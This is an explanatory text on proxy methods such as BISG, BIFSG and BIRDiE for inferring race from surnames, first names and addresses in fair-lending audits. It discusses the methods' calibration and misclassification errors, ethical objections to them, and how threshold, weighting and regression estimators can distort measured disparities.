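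Until recently, auditors had no census figures for this factor and used a list of first names from mortgage applications, which probably under-represents names common among groups with lower rates of home ownership. In April, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) provided counts of first names by race and Hispanic origin. The new tables list about 157,000 surnames and 54,000 first names. BIFSG needs the share of Black people who have a given name, but the tables make it easy to calculate the share of people with that name who are Black. Dividing this share by the Black share of the national population gives a number proportional to the one BIFSG needs, which is enough for the formula.

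*Statistical Methods for Imputing Race and Ethnicity*, a survey for the Society of Actuaries by Baeder, Baird and colleagues (2024), reports a test on 279,404 mortgage applications. Adding first names raised the correlation between estimated and self-reported group from 0.71 to 0.75 for Black applicants but only from 0.87 to 0.88 for Hispanic applicants, whose surnames were already informative.

BIFSG also assumes that first name and surname are independent given race. When they aren't, it counts the same evidence twice. If a surname implies odds of 4 to 1 that someone is Asian, and the first name implies the same odds only because the two names usually occur together, the correct probability is still 80%. BIFSG multiplies the two odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%.

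### The consumer bureau's 2014 build

The CFPB's implementation is a useful template because it includes the clerical decisions that the formula omits. Staff first cleaned the surnames, removing titles and suffixes such as "Jr". For a double surname like Smith-Jones, they looked up Smith, and tried Jones only if Smith was not in the table. The surname table they used, from 2000, had 151,671 names and covered about 90% of the population.

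The geographic data came from the 2010 census and covered only adults. If the software could match an address to an exact building, staff used the racial makeup of its block group, a census area smaller than a tract. If the block group had no residents, they used the tract. If the software could match an address only to a street or ZIP code, they used the figures for the whole ZIP code. They dropped applicants whose addresses it could not match even to a ZIP code.

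They also dropped everyone whose surname was not in the table. The mortgage test began with 216,798 applications and lost 26,363, or 12%, almost all because of unlisted surnames. Dropping people with unlisted surnames probably removes a larger share of Asian applicants than of White ones. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, matched voters in North Carolina and Florida to the 2020 surname table and found no match for 16 to 18% of Asian voters and 10 to 12% of Hispanic voters, compared with 6 to 11% of White voters. Many other users of BISG keep unmatched people and estimate their group from their address alone.

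In April 2017, CFPB examiners switched to the 2010 surname table and added to it 5,155 names that appeared only in the 2000 version. In April 2024, they switched to neighborhood figures from the 2020 census. Anyone judging an audit should ask which tables the auditor used and what happened to the unmatched applicants.

### Why the probabilities can be wrong for loan applicants

Census figures describe everyone who lives in an area, but an auditor needs probabilities for the people who applied. In 2010, 12% of American adults were Black, compared with 6% of mortgage applicants whose race was reported. The table shows how this affects calibration in the CFPB's test. It compares the number of Black applicants implied by the BISG probabilities with the number who reported being Black.

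| Estimated probability of being Black | Applicants | Black applicants implied by BISG | Reported Black | Share reported Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 160,733 | 1,859 | 1,466 | 0.9% |
| 40–50% | 2,229 | 997 | 738 | 33% |
| 50–60% | 1,680 | 922 | 736 | 44% |
| 80–90% | 1,517 | 1,293 | 1,222 | 81% |
| 90–100% | 3,693 | 3,548 | 3,408 | 92% |
| All, including bands not shown | 190,435 | 14,262 | 11,871 | 6.2% |

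BISG overstates the number of Black applicants by 20%. If its probabilities were calibrated, the third and fourth columns would match. As a share of the people in each band, the error is largest in the middle bands.

In an invented example, a neighborhood has 400 Black and 600 White adults, and 5% of the Black adults and 10% of the White adults apply for a mortgage. That makes 20 Black and 60 White applicants, so 25% of applicants are Black. But BISG would still estimate a 40% probability of being Black for an applicant whose name gives no information about race. An auditor who knew the two application rates could correct this by multiplying the odds of 40 to 60 by 5/10, which gives 20 to 60, or 25%. But the rates are usually unknown, and they may differ between neighborhoods or lenders.

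The source data also introduce errors. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues note that the census often undercounts minority groups. They propose adding information about the specific pool of people to the standard proxy. Another option is to recalibrate the probabilities on a validation sample, although the people who respond may differ from those who don't.

### Later variants

Fully Bayesian BISG addresses a problem caused by zeros in census counts. The neighborhood in the second Smith example had no Asian residents in the census, so standard BISG gives any applicant living there a zero probability of being Asian, even one named Nguyen. But the applicant's family may have moved in after the census, or the Census Bureau may have replaced a small count with a zero to protect privacy. The fully Bayesian version allows for errors in the census counts, so it treats a zero count as "very few" rather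 than none. Its developers also added names from the voter files of six Southern states, including about 338,000 surnames.

*A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) addresses the dependence between surname and place. The census reports race by surname and race by area, but not how common each surname is in each area. Voter files provide that information, even in states that don't record voters' race. The method starts from the BISG estimates and repeatedly rescales them until they match all three sets of totals, a technique called raking. In the Park example, the voter file would show that few people in the Vietnamese neighborhood have that surname, and raking would adjust the estimates accordingly. The method still has no direct data on race for each combination of surname and place, so it reduces the dependence problem without removing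 it.

Dasanaike and Imai estimate race and ethnicity for people whose surnames are missing from the census tables. They use a language-processing model to turn each name into a list of numbers, so that names with similar spellings or origins get similar numbers. They then train a neural network on the names in the tables, and it can estimate probabilities for names it has never seen. They trained a second version on the full names of two million voters in four Southern states. To test the methods, they compared the estimated and actual racial makeup of census tracts. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, the average error in the Hispanic share was 12.2 percentage points with standard BISG, 9.6 with the surname network and 3.0 with the full-name network.

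Other researchers replace Bayes' rule with classifiers trained on people whose race is known. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity* (Decter-Frain, 2022) compared such classifiers with BISG on voter data and found that even a fairly simple statistical model could predict individuals' race substantially better. But these classifiers' predictions also depend on the racial makeup of their training data. Dasanaike and Imai's full-name network helped less with Hispanic voters in Florida, who make up a larger share of the population there than in the four states used for training. An auditor therefore has to check a trained classifier on people like the auditee's applicants, as they would BISG.

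*Measuring Descriptive Representation at Scale* (Lee and Velez, 2025) combined BISG with an image-recognition model to estimate the race of public officials. A photograph mainly indicates how other people are likely to perceive someone, so the method suits audits of biased treatment by staff who meet applicants. An online lender may have no photographs, and collecting them for an audit would be far more intrusive than using names already on file.

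### Which other traits can be estimated

The approach works for a trait if names or neighborhoods differ sharply between groups and the auditor has data on those differences. Sex is the easiest trait to estimate because most first names are strongly associated with one sex. The CFPB estimated it from the Social Security Administration's baby name records. But with only two categories, this method misclassifies nonbinary people.

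Researchers can also estimate religion and more specific ethnic groups in some places. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, replace the surname table with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. They tested the method on religious sects in Lebanon's voter file, Chinese and Japanese residents in the 1900 US census, and modern American voters. The lists alone are unreliable. For example, one list of Asian surnames included Lee, although most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. The method therefore uses the lists to sort names into clusters, then compares where each cluster is common with where each group lives.

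The neighborhoods from the earlier example show how this works. Group A makes up 80% of the population in North and 20% in South. Suppose that 17% of people in North and 8% in South have a certain type of surname. If $a$ and $b$ are the percentages of groups A and B with such names, then

$$0.8a+0.2b=17,\qquad 0.2a+0.8b=8,$$

so $a=20$ and $b=5$. Someone in North with one of these names has a probability of $0.8\times20/17$, or 94%, of belonging to group A. In South the figure is 50%. No table of names by group was necessary, but the calculation still assumes that within each group the names are equally common in both places.

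BISG performs poorly for Native American and multiracial people. Of the 248 American Indian or Alaska Native applicants in the CFPB's test, 238 had an estimated probability below 10% of belonging to that group. All five applicants with an estimated probability above 90% had reported being White. Adding up the probabilities gives a total of 431 Native American applicants, but most of that total comes from applicants outside the group. BISG cannot estimate disability or sexual orientation, so the auditor has to ask people or find other records.

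### Accuracy among North Carolina voters

North Carolina's voter file records the race each voter stated when registering, so researchers can check the estimates against it. Xin and colleagues applied BIFSG to 1,851,858 voters in the state's 100 ZIP codes with the most voters and labeled each person with their most likely group. They used ZIP codes instead of block groups, which are smaller and might give somewhat better results. Each row of the table shows the people given one label, and each column shows the people who stated one group.

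| Label | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | All with this label | Share of labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 17,907 | 448 | 380 | 6,298 | 1,815 | 26,848 | 66.7% |
| Black | 1,836 | 280,480 | 3,983 | 11,346 | 82,036 | 379,681 | 73.9% |
| Hispanic | 1,087 | 2,765 | 74,506 | 6,997 | 15,313 | 100,668 | 74.0% |
| Other | 4,089 | 10,060 | 2,496 | 7,327 | 12,737 | 36,709 | 20.0% |
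| White | 6,533 | 140,072 | 12,409 | 22,671 | 1,126,267 | 1,307,952 | 86.1% |
| All in the group | 31,452 | 433,825 | 93,774 | 54,639 | 1,238,168 | 1,851,858 | |
| Share of the group found | 56.9% | 64.7% | 79.5% | 13.4% | 91.0% | | |

The label is right for 81% of voters overall, a figure that mostly reflects the large White majority. Xin and colleagues give 73.9% as the accuracy for Black voters, but this figure is precision, the share of people labeled Black who say they are Black (280,480 of 379,681). Recall, the share of Black voters whom the method labeled Black, is 64.7% (280,480 of 433,825). Recall is lower because the method labeled 54,144 fewer people Black than there are Black voters. For Hispanic and White voters, recall is higher than precision because the method assigns each label to more people than there are in the group.

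The errors mainly label minority voters as White. BIFSG labeled 140,072 Black voters as White, nearly a third of all Black voters in the sample, and 82,036 White voters as Black. The first number is 1.7 times the second, although Xin and colleagues call the two comparatively balanced.

Precision also depends on the group's share of the pool, so an auditor can't assume the 73.9% holds for a lender's applicants. In North Carolina, the method wrongly labeled 7% of non-Black voters Black. If that rate and the 64.7% recall both held for 10,000 mortgage applicants, 600 of them Black, the method would correctly label about 388 Black applicants and wrongly label about 658 others as Black. Only 37% of the people labeled Black would be Black. The actual rates would probably differ somewhat, because the method's probabilities depend on names and neighborhoods, but labels are generally less reliable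 when the group is a smaller share of the pool.

### Errors from picking the likeliest group

Some of these mistakes come from wrong probabilities, but others come from turning each probability into a label and would occur even if every probability were right. Suppose 100 applicants each have a calibrated 30% probability of being Black and 70% probability of being White. About 30 of them are Black, but assigning each person to the most likely group would label all 100 as White.

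Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, measured both kinds of error in a commercial voter file that political campaigns use. They examined 6.4 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, including 1,447,516 Black voters. The vendor's labels undercounted Black voters by 28.2%, or about 408,000. When the researchers added up the vendor's probabilities without assigning labels, the undercount was 16.3%, or about 236,000, which came from miscalibrated probabilities. The other 11.9 percentage points, about 172,000 voters, came from labeling each voter with the most likely group.

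How much of the error comes from labeling depends on the quality of the probabilities. Chasalow and colleagues ran standard BISG on Florida voters and found that labels understated the Black share of the electorate by 2.2 percentage points, while the average of the probabilities understated it by only 0.8. Most of that error therefore came from labeling. For White voters, labels overstated the share by 5.8 points, while the average probability understated it by 1.4.

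Better data reduce the error from labeling each person with their likeliest group, but don't eliminate it unless the probabilities identify everyone perfectly. Dong and colleagues proved that, with calibrated probabilities, the overcount of the largest group can be as large as the average probability that the model assigns to wrong groups. This labeling method overcounts Black voters in Washington, D.C., and Asian voters in Hawaii, because they are the largest groups there.

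A stricter cut-off makes the individual labels more accurate but the group totals less accurate. With an 80% cut-off, 93% of the labels in the North Carolina file were correct, compared with 84% when everyone got a label. But 32% of voters had no label, and the undercount of Black voters grew. In the CFPB's mortgage test, the same cut-off classified 5,210 applicants as Black, less than half of the 11,871 who had reported being Black. Adding up the same probabilities without a cut-off gave 14,262, about 20% too many.

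If an auditor needs a label for each person, Dong and colleagues suggest choosing all the labels together so that each group's total matches the sum of people's probabilities of belonging to it. In North Carolina, this reduced accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.1% and removed the error due to labeling, but it did not correct miscalibration in the probabilities. Most disparity audits don't need individual labels and can use the probabilities directly.

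### Who is misclassified

Argyle and Barber (2023), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, found that BISG's errors are strongly correlated with demographic and economic factors, and that members of minorities who live in wealthy, highly educated and politically active areas are the most likely to be misclassified as White. This makes the errors harder for an auditor to correct for than if they were spread evenly within each group.

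The formula explains much of this. The Smith in the 60% Black neighborhood had a 77% probability of being Black. In a neighborhood that is 95% White, 2% Black and 3% Hispanic, that probability would be 3.5%. A Black professional named Smith who moves from the first neighborhood to the second therefore changes from probably Black to almost certainly White in the auditor's data. Baeder and colleagues cite a study of lending data in which BISG became worse at identifying Black and Hispanic people as their incomes and credit scores rose. Income and credit scores also influence loan approval, so the misclassified people tend to have different outcomes from the rest of their group.

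Dasanaike and Imai attribute much of the income pattern to unlisted surnames, for which standard BISG uses only the neighborhood. Their full-name network greatly reduced the pattern among voters with unlisted surnames, but these voters were only about 12% of their sample, and the gains for everyone else were modest. The result is a good reason to handle unlisted names better, but an auditor should still expect errors to vary with income among people with listed surnames.

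Marriage and mixed heritage cause errors that a larger table of names won't fix. A woman who takes her husband's surname has a name that reflects his ancestry. A child with one Korean and one Irish parent usually inherits the surname of only one. In a test described by Baeder and colleagues, a Spanish surname list from the 1990 census identified 82% of Hispanic men but 77% of Hispanic women. A list of Asian surnames identified 74% of Vietnamese people but only 29% of Filipinos, many of whom have Spanish surnames. In a study of health insurance enrollees, a modified form of BIFSG was less accurate for children and young adults than for older people.

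Other name-based tools have similar problems. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) compares the output of four tools that guess gender and four that guess race or ethnicity with survey answers from 19,924 people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals. Error rates differed substantially across demographic groups. Academics are an unusual population, so the exact rates may not apply to borrowers, but an auditor should ask for error rates by age, sex and income as well as by race.

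### The objection to assigning people a race

Some critics object to inferring people's race or ethnicity, however accurate the estimates become. ADR UK's *Who gets to define ethnicity*, from a British program for research using government records, argues that people know their own identity better, and have more authority over it, than an outsider who assigns them one. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a critique of name-based inference in language research, raises ethical concerns and also questions whether names are a valid measure of such traits. Three of its authors are trans and think common inference tools would probably fail to interpret their names.

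Auditors usually reply that they report only aggregates, that nobody receives a different decision because of an estimated race, and that applicants never see a label. A 16.6% probability of being Black summarizes census data on people with a certain name in a certain place, and is not a claim about this particular Smith. Without such estimates, a lender that has no group data may never notice a disparity.

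The reply is persuasive for a well-run audit, but it depends on what happens to the file. To produce the aggregate, the auditor must estimate a probability for every person, and someone could later use those probabilities to market to people or make decisions about them. The auditor can limit this risk by keeping the probabilities away from the systems that decide applications, not creating individual labels, and deleting the file after the audit.

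Reporting only aggregate results helps less when the method consistently misclassifies members of a group. If BISG counts a Native American applicant as almost entirely White, that applicant's outcome goes mostly into the White approval rate, which makes any unfair treatment of Native American applicants harder to detect. Auditors who rely on BISG should state that they did not measure disparities for Native American or multiracial applicants, and should leave those groups out of the results table.

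## Turning group probabilities into a disparity estimate

BISG gives an auditor the probability that each applicant belongs to a given group, but measuring a disparity requires an approval rate for each group. Auditors usually calculate these rates from the probabilities with a threshold, weighting or regression estimator. The estimators can give very different results from the same records, even when every probability is correct.

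Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of two neighborhoods, East and West. Group B makes up 80% of applicants in East and 20% in West, and everyone else belongs to group A. The lender approved 270 applicants in East (54%) and 330 in West (66%). The auditor does not know anyone's group and, for now, can estimate it only from addresses, so each applicant in East gets an 80% probability of belonging to B and each applicant in West gets 20%.

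### Three estimates from the same records

Let $p_i$ be applicant $i$'s probability of belonging to group B, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if the lender approved the application and 0 otherwise. All gaps below are group A's approval rate minus group B's.

The threshold estimator labels an applicant B if $p_i$ is above a cut-off $q$, labels the applicant A if $1-p_i$ is above $q$, and drops everyone in between:

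$$\hat\delta_T=\text{mean}(Y_i\mid 1-p_i>q)-\text{mean}(Y_i\mid p_i>q)$$

With a cut-off of 50%, everyone in West counts as A and everyone in East as B, so the gap is 66 − 54 = 12 points.

The weighting estimator splits each applicant between the groups. Someone in East counts as 0.8 of a B applicant and 0.2 of an A applicant:

$$\hat\delta_W=\frac{\sum(1-p_i)Y_i}{\sum(1-p_i)}-\frac{\sum p_iY_i}{\sum p_i}=\frac{0.2\times270+0.8\times330}{500}-\frac{0.8\times270+0.2\times330}{500}$$

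This gives 63.6% for A and 56.4% for B, a gap of 7.2 points.

The regression estimator fits a straight line through outcomes and probabilities:

$$Y_i=\alpha-\delta\,p_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Between West and East, the probability of belonging to B rises by 60 percentage points and the approval rate falls by 12 points. A line through these two values therefore falls by 12/0.6, or 20 points, as the probability goes from zero to 100%. At zero, the line gives A's approval rate, 70%, and at 100% it gives B's, 50%. With more than two groups, the auditor regresses the outcome on all the group probabilities without a constant, and each coefficient is one group's approval rate.

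The choice of estimator could determine the outcome of a case. The adverse impact ratio is 0.89 with weighting, 0.82 with the threshold and 0.71 with regression, so the lender fails the four-fifths test only with regression.

### When 20 is right and when 7.2 is right

As with North and South, the records fit two opposite explanations of how the lender decides. If it approves 70% of A and 50% of B wherever they live, the true gap is 20 percentage points, and the regression estimator is correct. If it considers only the applicant's neighborhood, the true gap is 7.2 points, and the weighting estimator is correct.

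The truth could also lie between or beyond these cases. If A's approval rate is $d$ points higher than B's within each neighborhood, the overall gap is $7.2+0.64d$ points. The threshold estimator's 12 points is correct only if $d$ is 7.5, and nothing about the method makes that likely.

Each estimator therefore depends on an assumption about the lender. Regression assumes the exclusion condition, that the lender's decisions are unrelated to the proxy once true group is known, while weighting assumes they are unrelated to true group once the proxy is known. Both also need calibrated probabilities.

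### Why weighting usually understates the gap

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, derived the weighting estimator's error. Let $B_i$ be 1 if applicant $i$ really belongs to B, and let $Z_i$ be the proxy, here the neighborhood. People who share a proxy value form a proxy cell. Within a cell, the average of $B_iY_i$ equals the average of $B_i$ times the average of $Y_i$, plus the covariance of the two. Since the average of $B_i$ in the cell is the group probability, averaging over all cells gives

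$$E[B_iY_i]=E[p_iY_i]+E[\mathrm{Cov}(B_i,Y_i\mid Z_i)]$$

Dividing by B's share of applicants, $P(B)$, turns the left side into B's true approval rate and the first term on the right into the rate that weighting converges to in large samples. The error is therefore

$$\text{weighting rate for }B-\text{true rate for }B=-\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(B_i,Y_i\mid Z_i)]}{P(B)}$$

Suppose the true rates are 70% for A and 50% for B. The covariance in East is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.70) = −0.032, and it is the same in West. Dividing by $P(B)=0.5$ shows that weighting overestimates B's rate by 6.4 points, and the same calculation for A shows that it underestimates A's rate by 6.4 points. These errors add up to 12.8 points, so the estimated gap is 7.2 points instead of 20.

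Weighting mixes the outcomes of A applicants who live in B's neighborhoods into B's approval rate. If B applicants do worse than A applicants in every proxy cell, the estimated disparity is always too small. This pattern is common in lending, because people with the same surname and neighborhood still differ in income, savings and credit history, and those differences often correlate with race.

For two groups, the weighting and regression estimates have a fixed relationship:

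$$\hat\delta_W=\hat\delta_R\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{P(B)\,(1-P(B))}=20\times\frac{0.09}{0.25}=7.2$$

If the exclusion condition holds and the probabilities are calibrated, the fraction of the true gap that weighting recovers is the square of the correlation between group probability and true group. In the CFPB's mortgage test, that correlation was 0.70 for Black applicants, so under the exclusion condition weighting would recover only about half of a true gap. This estimate is rough because the probabilities in that test were not perfectly calibrated.

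### Why the threshold estimator can err in either direction

On the East and West records, the threshold estimate of 12 points is 8 points too low if only group matters and 4.8 points too high if only neighborhood matters. Mislabeling has two opposing effects. It shrinks the estimated gap by mixing members of the two groups, but it also widens the gap because the mislabeled people differ from the rest of their group. The B applicants whom the method labels A live in West, where approvals are higher, so removing them lowers the approval rate among the remaining B applicants.

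An example from Chen and colleagues shows how large the second error can be. A lender serves two neighborhoods of equal size, one rich and one poor. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighborhood and 30% of the poor one, and group B makes up the rest. The lender favors group B in both, approving 80% of B and 70% of A in the rich neighborhood, and 30% of B and 20% of A in the poor one. Overall, A's approval rate is 10 percentage points higher than B's, but the threshold estimator puts the gap at 46 points.

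The other estimators fail on this example too. Weighting gives 18.4 points, which is too high because B does better than A within each neighborhood. Regression gives 115 points, with approval rates of 107.5% for A and −7.5% for B. In a large sample with calibrated probabilities, impossible rates like these show that the exclusion condition is false.

The estimated gap also depends on the cut-off. Suppose four neighborhoods have equal numbers of applicants, B makes up 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of them, and approval rates are 52%, 58%, 62% and 68%. A 50% cut-off assigns the first two neighborhoods to B and the others to A, which gives a gap of 10 points. An 80% cut-off drops the middle two neighborhoods and gives a gap of 16 points, although the lender's decisions are the same. The true gap would be 20 points if approval depended only on group and 6.8 points if it depended only on neighborhood,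 and neither cut-off produces either figure.

Chen and colleagues tested the estimators on a public set of mortgage applications, with location as the only proxy for race. The threshold estimator generally overstated the gap, and the size of the error varied strongly with the cut-off. Weighting tended to understate the gap. An auditor who reports a threshold estimate should at least show it at several cut-offs.

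### Using surnames to separate group from place

Adding surnames can help the auditor determine how much of the difference between East and West comes from the neighborhoods themselves. Suppose that in both neighborhoods, 80% of group B and 20% of group A have "type 1" surnames. The auditor still cannot see anyone's group but can calculate the expected numbers.

| Neighborhood and surname | Applicants | Expected in group B | Approved |
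|---|---|---|---|
| East, type 1 | 340 | 320 (94.1%) | 177 (52.1%) |
| East, type 2 | 160 | 80 (50%) | 93 (58.1%) |
| West, type 1 | 160 | 80 (50%) | 99 (61.9%) |
| West, type 2 | 340 | 20 (5.9%) | 231 (67.9%) |

The two middle rows have the same group probability but different approval rates. If the exclusion condition held for surname and address together, their rates would be equal apart from chance. The neighborhood must therefore matter in its own right, assuming surnames do not. (With so few applicants, a difference of 3.8 points could easily be chance, but in a real audit with many more, this comparison is an informative check.)

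Comparing surnames within one neighborhood removes the neighborhood's effect. In East, the approval rate is 6.1 points lower for type 1 surnames than for type 2, and the probability of belonging to B is 44.1 points higher. Dividing 6.1 by 0.441 gives a gap of about 13.75 points between A and B in East. The calculation gives the same figure in West. The earlier formula then gives an overall gap of 7.2 + 0.64 × 13.75 = 16 points. On this table, weighting would give 9.5 points, and a regression on the full probabilities 18.

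McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, built this idea into a method called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation). An instrument is a variable that shifts the quantity of interest but has no other connection with the outcome. BIRDiE uses surname as an instrument for race. Its exclusion condition is that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who have the same race, live in the same place and share any other characteristics in the model. Race and place can both affect the outcome directly.

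The software starts from ordinary BISG probabilities and estimates each group's outcome rates. It then uses those rates to revise each person's probability. For example, if its current estimates are 70% for A and 50% for B, an approved applicant in East with an 80% probability of belonging to B drops to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.7}=74\%$$

and a rejected one rises to 87%. The software re-estimates the rates from the revised probabilities and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Weighting by the final probabilities gives the BIRDiE estimate. The bias formula explains why this works: the revised probabilities already take the outcome into account, so the leftover covariance between group and outcome disappears.

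Real data have thousands of surnames and many areas with few applicants. A mixed-effects version of BIRDiE lets each area have its own rates but pulls poorly measured rates toward the overall pattern. Unlike ordinary regression, BIRDiE also keeps every estimated rate between 0 and 100%.

McCartan and colleagues tested the method on a million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among White voters. The estimated gap was 24.1 points with weighting, 32.5 with likeliest-group labels and 48.5 with the mixed version of BIRDiE, which was much closer but still about 6 points too low. Using smaller census areas in the BISG step helped only slightly, so an auditor may gain more from changing the estimator than from improving the address data.

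### How the surname condition fails

A surname can affect the outcome directly. If a loan officer treats applicants with type 1 surnames worse regardless of group, the table above could arise even if A and B applicants with the same surname type and neighborhood have equal approval rates. The true gap would then be 9.5 points, and the weighting estimator would be correct. Surname-based methods are therefore a poor choice for auditing staff or software with access to names, where people often suspect name discrimination.

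Surnames can also reflect differences within a broad racial category, such as income differences between Indian and Vietnamese Americans. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames into finer ethnic groups and adding those groups to the model. If the estimate barely changes, the condition is more believable. They are also wary of first names, because parents choose them and they can reflect social class more than surnames do.

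The condition is stricter when the auditor wants a disparity adjusted for legitimate factors. To estimate the gap in approvals among applicants with similar credit scores, for example, surname must be unrelated to credit score among applicants of the same race in the same place, and unrelated to approval among those who also have the same credit score. BIRDiE can estimate this gap by treating each combination of decision and score band as a separate outcome, as long as there are few bands.

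### Regression on surnames alone

Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, propose a simpler method. They drop the address from the proxy and regress approvals on the probabilities that surnames alone imply:

$$P(Y_i=1\mid \text{surname}_i)=\sum_r P(r\mid \text{surname}_i)\,\beta_r$$

Here $\beta_r$ is the approval rate of group $r$. In the table, the lender approved 276 of the 500 applicants with type 1 surnames (55.2%) and 324 of the 500 with type 2 (64.8%). Group B makes up 80% of the applicants with type 1 surnames and 20% of those with type 2. Dividing the 9.6-point difference in approval rates by the 0.6 difference in B's share gives a gap of 16 points between the groups, the same as BIRDiE's.

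The exclusion condition is that surname is unrelated to approval within each race. Neighborhood may affect approval, as long as it doesn't make surname predictive of approval within a race. If applicants named Park mostly live in a rich Korean neighborhood and those named Nguyen in a poorer Vietnamese one, and neighborhood affects approval, then surname predicts approval among Asian applicants and the condition fails. BIRDiE is somewhat less vulnerable to this problem because it compares outcomes within areas, although its BISG probabilities also assume that surname and place are independent given race.

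Regression on the full BISG probabilities needs the stricter condition, which covers surname and address together. In a 2021 simulation by Richard Pace, which Fisher and colleagues discuss, the regression recovered the difference in fees when the lender based the fee on race. Its estimate was substantially biased when the condition failed because the lender based the fee on the median income of the applicant's area. In Fisher and colleagues' own simulation, which had five areas, regression did worse than the threshold and weighting estimators only once living in one of the areas changed approval rates by about 30 percentage points. That figure depends on how the simulation was set up, so an auditor should not treat it as a safety margin.

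### The Los Angeles mortgage test

Fisher and colleagues also tested the estimators on 54,248 applications for home purchase loans in the Los Angeles area in 2023. The public records include race and census tract but no names, so the researchers gave each applicant a random surname from those common in the applicant's racial group, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. The adverse impact ratio between Black and White applicants, calculated from recorded race, was 86.9%.

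Weighting with standard BISG probabilities typically missed this ratio by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the best method. That method differed in two ways. It used regression on the BISG probabilities, and it adjusted the assumed racial makeup of the applicants for their incomes. Standard BISG used the area's population shares, which were 45.1% Hispanic and 6.1% Black. The income adjustment lowered these to 26.0% and 5.0%, closer to the applicants' actual 17.4% and 3.4%. The threshold and weighting estimators all put the ratio closer to equality than it was, mainly because they overstated the Black approval rate.

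The surname-only regression did worse than regression on BISG probabilities in this test. The design favored methods that use addresses, because only the surnames varied between repetitions. More importantly, random surnames satisfy the surname condition automatically. The test therefore shows how much an auditor gains if surnames have no link of their own to approval, but not whether that is true of real Los Angeles applicants.

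### Errors in both directions on real data

Xin and colleagues report that Baines and Courchane (2014) and Zhang (2018) ran the same regressions on mortgage data with BISG race and with self-reported race, and found that BISG tended to overstate disparities. Baines and Courchane prepared their study for a trade association of consumer lenders, which had an interest in that result, but Zhang's result was similar. A likely explanation is that BISG tends to misclassify Black applicants in wealthy, mostly White areas as White, so the people it labels Black are poorer than Black applicants in general.

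A 2023 study by Greenwald and colleagues of small-business loan applications on the online marketplace Lendio found the opposite, an understated disparity. According to Fisher and colleagues, the approval gap was 1.4 percentage points when weighted by BISG probabilities and 2.3 when the probabilities came from photographs. The photograph-based benchmark was closer to perceived race than to self-reported race, and it could have had its own errors. But the bias formula does predict an understatement if Black owners do worse than White owners with similar names and addresses.

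Assigning people group labels can overstate a gap, and weighting by group probabilities usually understates it, so an auditor can't correct for the use of proxies by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

Xin and colleagues separated the two opposing effects in a comparison of car insurance premiums. They assigned each of the 1.85 million North Carolina voters in their sample the average monthly premium for a driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code, with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. Racial differences could therefore arise only through ZIP code, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters' when race was self-reported, and $3.42 higher when BIFSG labeled each voter with their most likely group.

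Mislabeling alone should have made the gap smaller. To isolate this effect, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for their self-reported race, then compared the labeled groups. By the error counts given earlier, the group labeled Black includes 82,036 White voters, who lower its average to $2.08 above the average for self-reported White voters. The group labeled White includes 140,072 Black voters, who raise its average to $0.37 above that same baseline, so the gap between the labeled groups is only $1.71.

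The second effect added another $1.71. BIFSG uses ZIP codes to guess race, and insurers use them to set premiums. Because BIFSG tends to label people as members of the predominant group in their area, the people it labels Black are more concentrated in mostly Black, higher-premium ZIP codes than actual Black voters are. This resembles the version of the East and West example in which only the neighborhood matters and the threshold estimator overstates the gap.

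After adjustment for age, sex and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the labels still overstated the Black-White gap by about 30%, giving $2.27 instead of the $1.74 found with self-reported race. Without controls, the labels slightly understated the Hispanic and Asian gaps.

### Narrow intervals around the wrong number

A threshold estimate usually comes with a margin of error, which makes it look more reliable than it is. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) simulated 8,000 people in four groups, with correctly calibrated probabilities and an outcome that met the exclusion condition. For one combination of the group differences, the 95% interval from a regression on the probabilities contained the true value in 95% of 400 repetitions. With likeliest-group labels, the interval was 39% narrower and contained the true value in only 1% of repetitions. Coverage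 with these labels stayed between 1% and 6% in every variation of the design tested. Even rounding the probabilities to the nearest 0.2, rather than replacing them with labels, lowered coverage to 91%.

Coverage falls because a larger sample shrinks the interval without moving its center toward the truth. With bias $b$, standard error $s$ and $\nu=b/s$, Kurbucz gives the approximate coverage of a 95% interval as

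$$\Phi(1.96-\nu)-\Phi(-1.96-\nu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the two-neighborhood example, if the true gap is 20 points, the threshold estimate is 8 points too low. With 1,000 applicants its standard error is 3.1 points, so $\nu=2.6$ and about 26% of intervals contain the truth. With 4,000 applicants, fewer than one in 1,000 do.

An auditor can estimate this loss of coverage without group labels by treating the regression estimate as the truth, but this works only if the regression is right. The regression's interval accounts only for chance, not for error from a false exclusion condition.

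Two of Kurbucz's audits of real data show how much that condition matters. The first examined turnout among 464,700 registered voters in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, with surname as the only proxy for race and voting precinct as a control. By self-reported race, turnout was 0.55 standard deviations lower for Hispanic voters than for White voters and 0.53 lower for Asian voters. Regression on the surname probabilities gave 0.52 for both gaps, while labeling each voter with their most likely group gave 0.45 and 0.43. Regression failed on the much smaller Black-White gap, giving 0.01 when the true figure was 0.08.

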